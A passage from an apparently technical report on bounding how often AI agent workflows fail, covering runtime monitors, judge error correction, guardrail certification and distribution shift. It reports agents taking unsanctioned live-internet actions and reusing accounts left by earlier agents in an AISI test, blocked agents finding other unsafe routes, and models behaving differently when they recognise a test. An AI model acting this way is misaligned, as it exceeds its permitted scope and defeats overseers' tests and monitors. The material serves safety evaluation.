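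The household experiments used tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench and an agent running on gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0. Wang and Sun recorded 30 runs of each task and learned a chain from them. The last column of the table is a baseline calculated from the other figures. It shows the unsafe share that would remain if someone cancelled runs at random before they started, until task completion fell to the same level.

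| Monitoring | Unsafe | Tasks completed | Unsafe with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

The predictions are informative, since every setting does better than cancelling at random. Halting at θ = 0.9 is still a poor tradeoff, because for every 100 tasks it prevents 38 unsafe outcomes but loses 49 completed tasks. Re-prompting at the same threshold prevents about 27 unsafe outcomes and loses 12 completed tasks. AgentSpec, an earlier monitor from the same group that checks hand-written rules at each step, left 19.79% of outcomes unsafe.

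Re-prompting changes the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs no longer describes it. The 14.07% therefore had to be calculated by counting monitored runs. An agent that is blocked may also try another way to complete its task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

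### The guarantee and the 30 runs

The experiments use far fewer runs than ProbGuard's sample-size condition requires. Wang and Sun calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to satisfy the full guarantee for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. They used 30 per task and fairly describe the results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data. At the same confidence level, thirty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5% on the risk from the start, just under the 10% at which the strictest monitor acts. If a particular state appears in only three of those runs, and all three end safely, the upper bound on the risk from that state is 63%.

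(The upper figure of 100,000 also looks too low. The household chains had conditioning numbers of up to 481, and at that value the formula asks for more than 12 million visits to a state. To supply them, each of 100,000 runs would have to visit it over 120 times.)

Wang and Sun also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. At each step, an Apollo car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9%, so B is between 10 million and 100 million, which makes the full guarantee impractical. They instead used unsmoothed frequencies and the weaker guarantee for a single question, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Okamoto's formula gives the lower number for a margin of 0.1. Here too they used 30 runs per scenario.

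The weaker guarantee has a more basic limitation. Bazille and colleagues prove it only for the probability of failure from the *initial* state, but a monitor has to estimate the risk from the run's current state. Even with 1,016 runs, the theorem would not cover the predictions that trigger an intervention.

A margin of 0.1 is also coarse. It might be acceptable for a robot that fails 40% of the time, but it is 18 times the failure probability of version B. Estimating that probability to within 0.001 would take about 45,000 runs by the formula for H, even if it were the only quantity to estimate.

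In the driving tests, the monitor gave a warning before every violation, in one case 38.66 seconds ahead. The earliest warnings came at strict thresholds, which also cause more false alarms. On recorded drives without a violation, the false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. In one scenario, a left turn designed as a stress test, the predicted risk of collision was above 40% in every state listed before the crash or the arrival. Success at predicting such common failures is little evidence that the monitor can predict failures that occur in one run out of a thousand.

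Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, and cite the 65% reduction from ProbGuard's re-prompting. They add that such guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Testing the Markov premise on version B

More data cannot fix a Markov chain whose states leave out something important. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee covers estimation errors but not a poor choice of which facts the states include.

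Suppose the company fits a chain to an unlimited supply of logs from version B, and uses a single state for "attempt in progress", whether it is the first, second or third attempt. A run has on average 1 + 0.067 + 0.01865 = 1.08565 attempts. It produces 0.00542 wrong payments, so the frequency per attempt is 0.00542/1.08565 = 0.00499. It also produces 0.10035 rejections, or 0.0924 per attempt. With at most three attempts, the chain gives

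p = 0.00499 × (1 + 0.0924 + 0.0924²) ≈ 0.0055,

which is very close to the true 0.0054. (If the chain treats a handover as one more way for an attempt to end, in place of a fixed limit of three, the result is exactly 0.00542, as the theorem requires.)

After one rejection, two attempts remain, and the chain predicts a risk of

0.00499 × (1 + 0.0924) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%.

The true probability that the invoice is hard is now 0.269, and a hard invoice gets past the checker within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The true risk is therefore 0.269 × 0.19 = 0.051, or 5.1%, more than nine times the prediction. A monitor that uses the prediction with a limit of 2% would let all of these runs continue.

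The company can fix this by adding the missing history to the state, either as the fact "already rejected" or as the number of rejections.

| Question | True value | One state for all attempts | With "already rejected" | With number of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p with three attempts | 0.0054 | 0.0055 | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |
| Risk after one rejection | 0.051 | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| Risk after two rejections | 0.087 | 0.0050 | 0.040 | 0.087 |
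| p if only one attempt is allowed | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| p with unlimited attempts | 0.0200 | 0.0055 | 0.0064 | No data after the third |

The single-state chain gets only the first row right. It predicts that the number of attempts hardly matters, but removing retries would cut wrong payments by nearly two thirds and allowing unlimited retries would almost quadruple them. Adding the extra fact removes most of the error after one rejection. The chain still pools the second and third attempts, where 27% and 87% of invoices are hard, so its estimate of the risk after two rejections is off by half. A chain that counts rejections gives exact answers up to the third attempt but can't give any for later attempts.

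Some of these questions can be answered without a Markov chain. To bound p for a single attempt, the company can count the logged runs whose first attempt led to a wrong payment and apply the Clopper–Pearson method. This works whenever the outcome in question can be determined for each run from its log alone.

A company that trusts the corrected chain could hand each run to a person after its first rejection. This would reduce p from 0.0054 to 0.0020 but raise handovers from 1.5% to 6.7% of runs. About 95% of the runs handed over would not have led to a wrong payment anyway.

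### What the extra facts cost

Each added fact divides the same data among more states. Out of 1,000 runs, about 67 reach a second attempt and 19 reach a third. If 3 of the 67 end in a wrong payment, the estimated risk after a rejection is 4.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 11%. The company needs about 15,000 runs to observe 1,000 second attempts and about 54,000 to observe 1,000 third attempts.

Someone also has to know which facts to add. ProbGuard takes them from the safety rule, which saves work and is probably enough for the fork and the microwave. But a rule against wrong payments mentions payments and invoices, not earlier rejections, so this procedure would omit the fact that version B requires.

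*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) goes further and removes the choice of facts almost entirely by merging all points in the records that have the same last action. An agent with 6 to 42 kinds of action therefore gets a machine with one state for each, plus a start state. The learned machines measure how unusual a run looks compared with the recorded ones. This can flag failing runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software with a language model, before they finish. A Markov chain built on such states would have the same limitation as the single-state chain above, because it would not distinguish between extractions that followed different earlier steps.

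Checking a chain's fit may not reveal the problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits chains to the records of seven agent frameworks and compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test accepted all seven chains. In version B, the single-state chain predicts that 90.8% of runs finish at the first attempt, but the true figure is 93.3%. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated runs, the test rejects a chain at the 5% level only if the largest gap is at least about 6 percentage points, so it would usually accept this chain too.

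A more direct check is to split the records by history. In version B, the checker rejects 6.7% of first attempts and 28% of second ones. In 1,000 runs, it rejects about 19 of the 67 second attempts, compared with the four or five expected if attempts were independent. The company can see this in its logs without judging any payments.

### Learning while the workflow runs

AgentGuard, Koohestani's proposed framework, keeps learning after deployment. The developer defines the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a function call that logs each transition. A background process updates the estimated probabilities and periodically passes the model to Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM. The results can raise an alert or start an automatic response. These updates could help when behaviour changes over time, whereas ProbGuard's chains are fixed before deployment. Koohestani acknowledges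 that rechecking the whole model takes a lot of computation for complex agents.

AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process, so its results depend on how the analysis resolves the agent's open choices. Suppose a program-repair agent uses one tool 75% of the time, succeeding with probability 0.2, and another tool 25% of the time, succeeding with probability 0.6. Its overall chance of success is 0.30. The query that Koohestani suggests for predicting success computes the *maximum* probability, which is 0.60 because it assumes the agent always picks the better tool. The maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is a cautious estimate, but it is a poor forecast of what this agent will do.

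The evaluation of AgentGuard is a proof of concept, showing that the software can be built and attached to a working agent. Koohestani connected it to RepairAgent, an existing program-repair agent, and describes what it could estimate there: how likely a fix is, how many more cycles the fix will take, and how likely the agent is never to write one. The paper does not compare any prediction with the actual outcome or give a minimum sample size for the learned probabilities.

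## Errors in recognising unsafe states

The bounds from test runs assume that the judge scores every run correctly. If the judge makes mistakes, counting its flags bounds the probability that it *flags* a run, which generally differs from p.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the flagged rate

A judge's sensitivity s is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of safe runs that it passes. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the run is unsafe and the judge notices, which has probability p·s, or the run is safe and the judge raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The flagged rate is therefore

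f = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Suppose 0.2% of states are unsafe (p = 0.002), and a detector flags 90% of unsafe states (s = 0.9) and correctly leaves 99% of safe states unflagged (c = 0.99). The fraction of all states it flags is then f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 0.0018 + 0.00998, or about 1.2%. That is nearly six times the true rate of unsafe states, and 85% of the flags are false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate p. False alarms and misses cancel out when p = (1 − c)/((1 − c) + (1 − s)), which is 9.1% here. When p is below that value, f is larger than p, so an upper bound on f is also valid for p, though loose. But if the judge never raises a false alarm (c = 1), f is 0.0018, and an upper bound on f may be too low for p.

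### Correcting the rate by inversion

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to a language model's failure rate, assuming that the judge flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones. With the exact values above, it gives the correct rate, 0.00178/0.89 = 0.002.

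The tester has to estimate c, and when p is small, small errors in c greatly change the corrected value. An estimate of 0.995 gives a corrected value of 0.0076, while an estimate of 0.985 gives −0.0036, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge had passed 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged rate below 3.2% would have given a negative estimate. Negative estimates are not a problem for common events, but they rule out the method for rare failures.

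Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in f, s and c together. Suppose the judge flags 35 of 3,000 test runs, and in separate labelled data it flagged 90 of 100 unsafe runs and passed 990 of 1,000 safe ones. Their 95% interval for p then runs from 0 to 0.010. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. However, they varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points, so they did not test any rates between 0 and 5%.

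The interval also widens as the judge gets worse. The variance is proportional to 1/(s + c − 1)² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*), so a judge with s + c − 1 = 0.2 needs about 20 times as much data as one with 0.89, other things being equal.

### An upper bound that remains valid

A safety claim needs only an upper bound, and this is easier to get than a corrected estimate. The false-alarm term in the formula for f cannot be negative, so p·s ≤ f, and hence

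p ≤ f/s.

The tester computes an upper confidence bound on f and a lower confidence bound on s, and divides the first by the second. If each bound is wrong with probability δ/2, the result holds with confidence of at least 1 − δ. It holds for any specificity, so the tester does not need to estimate c.

Suppose 3,000 runs produce no flags. With δ/2 = 0.025, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on f is 0.00123. If the judge flagged 90 of 100 labelled unsafe runs, the lower bound on s is 0.824. The upper bound on p is then 0.00123/0.824 = 0.0015. With a perfect judge, it would be 0.0010.

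| Labelled unsafe runs | Flagged | Lower bound on s | Bound on p after 3,000 runs without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.478 | 0.0026 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.824 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.964 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.880 | 0.0014 |

A hundred labelled examples are nearly as good as a thousand. The first row shows why the tester should not treat an observed sensitivity of 100% as exact. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation with a Jeffreys prior, which leaves some uncertainty even when the judge missed nothing. It concludes that 48 labelled examples for each version compared are too few for a precise corrected result.

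A judge with c = 0.99 will almost always flag at least one of 3,000 runs. In the example with 35 flags, dividing the two bounds gives a loose bound of 0.020. A person can tighten it by reading those 35 runs and discarding the false alarms. If five are real failures, the bound on the rate of confirmed flags is 0.0039, and dividing by 0.824 gives 0.0047. This is valid only if the person never dismisses a real failure. Otherwise, s must be the sensitivity of the judge and the person together.

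Reading only the flagged runs also makes larger tests practical. A judge with c = 0.99 would flag about 30,000 of the three million runs needed for a target of 10⁻⁶, cutting the reading from 50,000 hours to 500. The test would need more runs if any flagged run were a real failure or if the judge's sensitivity were below 1.

### The scarcity of unsafe examples

The tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity, s, on unsafe runs, which a good workflow rarely produces. If the probability of an unsafe run, p, is 0.002, a person has to read about 50,000 runs to find 100 unsafe ones. Those labels alone give an upper bound on p of 0.0024, without using the judge. Searching only the runs the judge flagged is quicker, but it would make any judge appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, because it leaves out the unsafe runs the judge missed.

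The effort can be worthwhile if the company reuses the measured sensitivity for later versions of the workflow. This assumes that the new version's failures are as easy to spot as the old one's. Fiedler tested a similar assumption with judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, s + c − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using shared error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* likewise applies error rates from comparisons involving AI reviews to pairs of human reviews, and describes this as plausible but untested.

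The company could instead stage failures, for example by changing digits in correct payments. But staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones. If the judge catches 100 of 100 staged errors, the bound after 3,000 runs without a flag is 0.0013. If it catches only half of the real errors, the bound from the same runs can be no lower than 0.0025. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem on online platforms. If the riskiest and most widely seen content is also the hardest to classify, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for that content.

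The labels can also be wrong. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One reported 15 and the other 9, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Sensitivity measured against such labels covers only the failures that people recognise.

### Prediction-powered inference

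Human labels and a judge's verdicts can also be combined without estimating s and c. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of runs and a person labels a random sample of the same kind of runs. The estimate is

p̂ = h + λ(f_all − f_lab),

where h is the share of labelled runs that the person called unsafe, and f_all and f_lab are the shares that the judge flagged in the large set and in the labelled sample. The original method sets λ = 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance, so it can mostly ignore a poor judge.

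*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Its formulas also show how much a judge helps when failures are rare. The table applies them to p = 0.002 and s = 0.9, with an unlimited number of judged runs. Each entry is the number of human labels needed for a given precision, relative to the number needed with human labels alone.

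| Method | c = 0.99 | c = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.4 | 0.17 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.1 | 0.15 |
| PPI++, best λ | 0.86 | 0.15 |

When the judge raises false alarms on 1% of safe runs, two of the three methods are much worse than ignoring the judge, and the third saves only 14% of the labels. With one false alarm in 10,000 safe runs, all three save more than 80%. Lee and colleagues derive a criterion by which the Rogan–Gladen correction helps in this example only if c is above about 0.9986. They also compared seven model judges with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. A small GPT-4.1 model was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

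Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample with the same share of unsafe runs as the test. If the company labels equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs to learn more about the judge's misses, the estimate with λ = 1 averages 0.057 instead of 0.002. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid, as Lee and colleagues point out, because it measures s on unsafe runs and c on safe runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would avoid the bias in prediction-powered inference, but it would contain only about two unsafe runs. If it contains none and the judge flags no runs in the sample or the test, the usual interval for prediction-powered inference has zero width, like the normal interval after a clean record.

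In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a certification test for whether a failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. They estimate s and 1 − c from human labels, convert the tolerance into a limit on the flagged rate, and lower that limit to allow for uncertainty. They claim in the abstract to control false certification with finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow.

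Feng and colleagues' formula relies on an approximation that can be too lenient when failures are rare. If the judge made no mistakes on the labelled data, the formula certifies a tolerance of 0.003 after 900 runs without a flag, whereas the exact bound requires 998. With a perfect judge and a true failure probability p of 0.003, the workflow passes 6.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The error can be much larger when the labelled data contain few unsafe examples, because a judge that caught five out of five is treated as perfect. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and very small labelled sets, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

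### Rule checks and judgements of meaning

Code can detect that a workflow paid the wrong account by comparing records, without interpreting language. For test invoices whose correct amount and payee the company already knows, a few lines of code can compare them with the payment. This check has s = c = 1 if the reference data are right and the comparison covers everything the rule forbids. τ-bench similarly compares the final state of the database with the intended one. Rautenberg and Schippkus observe that a model judge is often perfect when it only has to confirm that an answer is exactly a given word, but ordinary code can do that too.

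Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. A human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Many of the agent's known problems concerned the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order, which a program could have checked against the order system.

The model judge had detected many such problems, writing 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations in a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice", and the gate did not use those scores. Only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed assertions triggered the gate. The relevant sensitivity is therefore that of the whole procedure, including the software that turns a verdict into a recorded failure.

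The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate as zero or less when a gate flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a record allows no bound on the true rate without independent human data. This is correct if the gate's sensitivity is unknown or negligible, but if human-labelled examples show that the sensitivity is high, a record without flags gives the tightest bound.

Rules about meaning, such as "never mislead a supplier", usually need a person or a model to judge them, and the result depends on what the judge counts as a violation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that its failure rates were particularly sensitive to the boundary between a safe answer and a failure to refuse. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and recommend a further check focused on borderline cases. At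 p = 0.002, a random check of 100 runs would include no unsafe runs 82% of the time, so it would reveal almost nothing about s.

False alarms limit how small a probability can be estimated accurately. Angell and colleagues list their use of a model judge as a limitation of their method. Their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request can be right only if the judge flags harmless answers less often than that.

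### Choosing a judge with a certified miss rate

A company can improve a model judge by rewriting its prompt, but if it tests many prompts on the same examples and picks the best, that prompt's score overstates its performance. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, where they bound the missed-attack rate, 1 − s, of guardrails, which are judges that block attacks on a system or leaks from it.

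Their simpler procedure, CPS, has three steps:

1. Generate 20 candidate prompts from training data.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each candidate's missed-attack rate from separate attack examples, allowing each bound a twentieth of the total chance of error δ.
3. Among the candidates whose bound is below the target, choose the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified prompt meets the target. A second procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. It reveals only limited information about the certification examples at each step, so that the rewriting does not invalidate the bound.

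The experiments used δ = 0.10, targets of 0.10 to 0.30, and between 140 and 903 attack examples for certification. CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings (prompt injection uses hidden instructions meant to take over a model), while CRISP found one in all 12. Every certified prompt met its target on fresh test data. In 50 repetitions with new data splits at a target of 0.20, CRISP certified a prompt 49 times, and all 49 met the target.

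These targets are loose because sample size limits what the method can certify. With 149 attack examples and 20 candidates, even a prompt that missed no attacks would get a bound of 3.5%. In one test, the prompt chosen for the strictest target also blocked 42% of harmless inputs. Still, a certified missed-attack rate of 0.10 means that s is at least 0.90, which is the value a tester needs for the bound f/s. The tester then has to add the error probabilities of the two bounds. The certificate covers single inputs from the same source as the examples, so it does not apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

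### Harms after the run and harms nobody specified

Some harms appear only after a run has ended. A supplier may complain three weeks later about a missing payment, or a program that an agent changed may fail at the end of the month. If the judge checks only the last state of the run, it can recognise such a harm only if that state already shows the cause, such as a payment to the wrong account.

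The company can extend the definition of a run to include a follow-up period, say 30 days, and score the run at the end of it. The follow-up works like a judge whose sensitivity is the share of harms that appear within that period. If 3,000 runs cause no visible harm within 30 days, and at least 60% of harms appear by then, the bound on p is 0.0010/0.6 = 0.0017. The 60% has to be estimated from records of past incidents, which may be incomplete if some harms were never discovered.

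A harm may also arise from several runs together. If two runs each pay the same invoice, both payments match the invoice, and only the ledger shows that the second is a duplicate. A tester who resets the ledger before every run to keep the runs independent will never see this failure.

The bound also doesn't cover kinds of harm that the specification omits. People found 30 recurring problems in the ordering agent. The judge's scoring form had no category for 15 of them, including two that concerned safety, such as allergens, and more runs with the same form would not have added the missing categories.

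Open-ended review gives a weaker bound on such harms. Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen runs in full, without a list of forbidden states, and find nothing harmful. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs contain a harm that these readers would have recognised. If they find a new kind of harm, the company can add it to the specification and have the judge rescore the stored runs, provided the logs contain the necessary information.

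## When test runs differ from deployment

A confidence bound holds for live runs only if the test runs are independent and come from the same process as the live runs. Companies can break either condition without noticing.

### Average and worst-case inputs

Let f(x) be the probability that a run on input x reaches an unsafe state, and P(x) the probability of that input in the test. The bound limits the average,

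p = Σ P(x) · f(x), where the sum runs over all inputs x.

A bound p on the average failure probability also limits how common bad inputs can be. At most a share p/t of inputs can have f(x) ≥ t, because a larger share would raise the average above p. Suppose a tester of version B sees two wrong payments in 1,000 runs and reports the bound 0.0063. If that bound holds, at most 2.3% of invoices can have a failure probability of 0.271 or more. But the bound does not limit the failure probability of any single invoice, and a few invoices might fail every time.

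An attacker can look for those invoices. If the attacker sends version B invoices with many different layouts, the first wrong payment comes after 185 invoices on average. Each further invoice with that layout has a 27.1% chance of causing a wrong payment, and ten of them have a 96% chance of causing at least one. The average error rate therefore understates the risk even from an attacker who starts without knowing which layouts are hard.

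To bound the worst case for conversations, Liu, Chong and colleagues divide the possible states into modes, which are regions of similar meaning. They take the lowest probability that a turn stays safe within each mode, and the lowest for each move between modes, then search for the path with the lowest combined value. The resulting bound covers every path they consider feasible. However, it requires the minimum of each probability over inputs, which a random sample of conversations cannot establish.

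### Input distributions as programs

To draw test inputs at random, a tester first has to write down a distribution. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduce a programming language for this purpose. The programmer describes possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be questions, diseases or objects in a street scene, with edges between related nodes. For each test run, the program:

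1. selects nodes at random, using weights that the programmer chooses;
2. inserts their text into a template, and calls another tool if the prompt should be an image;
3. sends the prompt to the model and has a judge score the response.

A confidence interval is computed after a set number of runs, for example by the Clopper–Pearson method. The runs are independent and identically distributed only if the external tools keep no memory between runs and their output probabilities stay constant. Chaudhary and colleagues make both conditions part of the language's contract, so a language model used as a judge needs a new session for every run.

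In one application, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% on a distribution of generated driving scenes with right turns in the rain. This is strong evidence of a fault, but a car's failure rate also depends on how often it encounters such scenes. If they made up 1% of the car's decisions and resembled the generated ones, they would contribute at least 0.9 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

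For the payment workflow, a program could generate each invoice by choosing a supplier, a layout and a scan quality. The share of hard layouts would be a number in the program. If the programmer entered 1% instead of the true 2%, tests of version B would give valid bounds on 0.00271, which is half the real p. An auditor can at least see the 1% and question it, which is harder when the test set is an unexplained folder of invoices.

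Estimating probabilities for conversations also requires a distribution over the user's replies, which depend on what the model has just written. Angell and colleagues say their importance-sampling method would need this missing model of user replies to cover conversations.

### Conversations from a question graph

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a conversation leads to a catastrophic answer. Their framework, C³LLM, starts from a harmful request and a graph of 100 related but less harmful questions. Edges connect questions that are similar but not near-duplicates. For each pairing of a harmful request with one of four sampling methods, they sample 50 conversations from the graph and compute a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for 40 cybercrime requests.

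| How the questions are drawn | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, each with a 20% chance of an added jailbreak | 0.721–0.935 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.086–0.314 |
| Along a path of related questions | 0.472–0.753 | 0.123–0.371 | 0.229–0.508 |
| Along a path that ends close to the harmful request | 0.543–0.813 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.309–0.597 |
| Adaptively, taking refusals into account | 0.543–0.813 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.318–0.607 |

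Random questions with jailbreaks (text intended to make a model ignore its safety training) are the most dangerous distribution for DeepSeek-R1 and the least dangerous for the other two models. A single figure for "the risk of a conversation" would therefore depend on which of four reasonable distributions the tester chose.

No real user picks questions uniformly from such a graph, but an attacker could, so the lower limits also hold for the success rate of the best possible attack. A skilled attacker may succeed more often than random drawing does, so the upper limits do not apply to attacks. If a model gave no catastrophic answers in 50 conversations, its upper limit would be 0.071 for that distribution, but the attacker's success rate could still be close to 1.

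Estimating the risk to ordinary users from these figures also requires knowing how often such conversations occur. If one conversation in 1,000 were of this kind, these conversations would add at most 0.001 to the overall failure probability, even if the model failed in every one.

Tests with single questions do not transfer well to conversations either. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime request and drawing method. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in 22. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed tests can underestimate risk, but acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable because each describes a different distribution.

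### Bounds under a changed input distribution

If the tester knows how far the live inputs differ from the test inputs, the bound can be adjusted. Suppose inputs have probabilities P(x) in the test and Q(x) in use, and the workflow itself is unchanged, so f(x) stays the same. Then

p_use − p_test = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · f(x).

Inputs that are less likely in use than in the test cannot increase this difference. For the others, f(x) is at most 1, so the difference is at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the inputs that are more likely in use. This sum is the total variation distance, TV, which is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. Hence

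p_use ≤ p_test + TV.

Alternatively, suppose no input is more than Γ times as likely in use as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ Γ · P(x). Then

p_use = Σ Q(x) · f(x) ≤ Γ · Σ P(x) · f(x) = Γ · p_test.

In practice the tester replaces p_test with its upper confidence bound. The table uses the exact value for version B, 0.00542, to show the effect of the shift alone.

| Change in the post | TV | Γ | Bound from TV | Bound from Γ | Actual p in use |
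|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard invoices rise from 2% to 3% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.0154 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| All invoices are hard | 0.98 | 50 | 0.985 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 0.1% of invoices have a layout absent from the test | 0.001 | Infinite | 0.0064 | None | 0.0054 to 0.0064 |

The TV bound is always at least TV, so even a 1% shift puts it above a target of 0.003. The Γ bound suits rare failures better, but one new kind of input makes it useless. The tester can combine the two bounds by treating new inputs separately. If new inputs make up a share η of live inputs, and Γ covers the rest, then p_use ≤ Γ · p_test + η.

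For text, TV and Γ are usually unknown. Almost every long text in a sample appears only once, so two samples from the *same* distribution may have no text in common, and comparing their frequencies would then give an estimated TV of 1. Γ is even harder to estimate because it depends on the single most extreme input, which the tester may never have seen.

Testers can compare features instead, such as language, length or supplier. But two sets of texts can match on every measured feature and still differ in something that causes failures. The TV between the feature distributions is at most the TV between the texts, so it gives only a lower limit on the latter, while a safety bound needs an upper limit. A classifier that tries to tell test inputs from live ones has the same limitation. On an equal mix of the two, no classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so an accuracy of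 60% means that TV is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that TV is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Changed models, tools and safeguards

When a provider updates a model, f(x) can change even if the invoices stay the same. The two inequalities still hold if P and Q describe complete runs instead of inputs, but Γ then grows with the length of the text, as the weights in importance sampling do. A changed search tool or database can also lead the workflow into states that never occurred in the test.

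A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much the choice of model and configuration matters. AISI ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

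| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 10 of 122 runs failed (8.2%), but the failure rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving all seven models equal weight would lower the overall rate to 3.4%. A binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 14%, but it assumes that the runs are independent and share the same failure probability, which is not the case here. The runs mix several models, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

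The public cannot use the models in this configuration, and AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Restoring the filters or restricting internet access might reduce the rate greatly, while a different task might increase it. Someone would have to test the new configuration to find out.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond to signs that it is in a test. Suppose every test invoice has a number beginning with "TEST" and no live invoice does. The test and live distributions then share no inputs, so TV is 1 and Γ is infinite. This is harmless if the model ignores the prefix, but if it behaves differently when the prefix is present, the test runs are no evidence about live ones.

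Srivastava's argument about hidden triggers applies here. A trigger that always causes a failure might appear in one test input in a million but one live input in a hundred. A test of 1,000 runs would then miss the trigger 99.9% of the time, but p in use would be at least 1%. No statistical method can correct for this unless the tester knows that the trigger exists.

The direction of the error is also unclear. An agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would in use, but an agent that mistakes a real network for a simulated one may be more reckless. In the July test, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. It describes the evidence so far as mixed, so the counts above cannot be split by whether the agent suspected a test.

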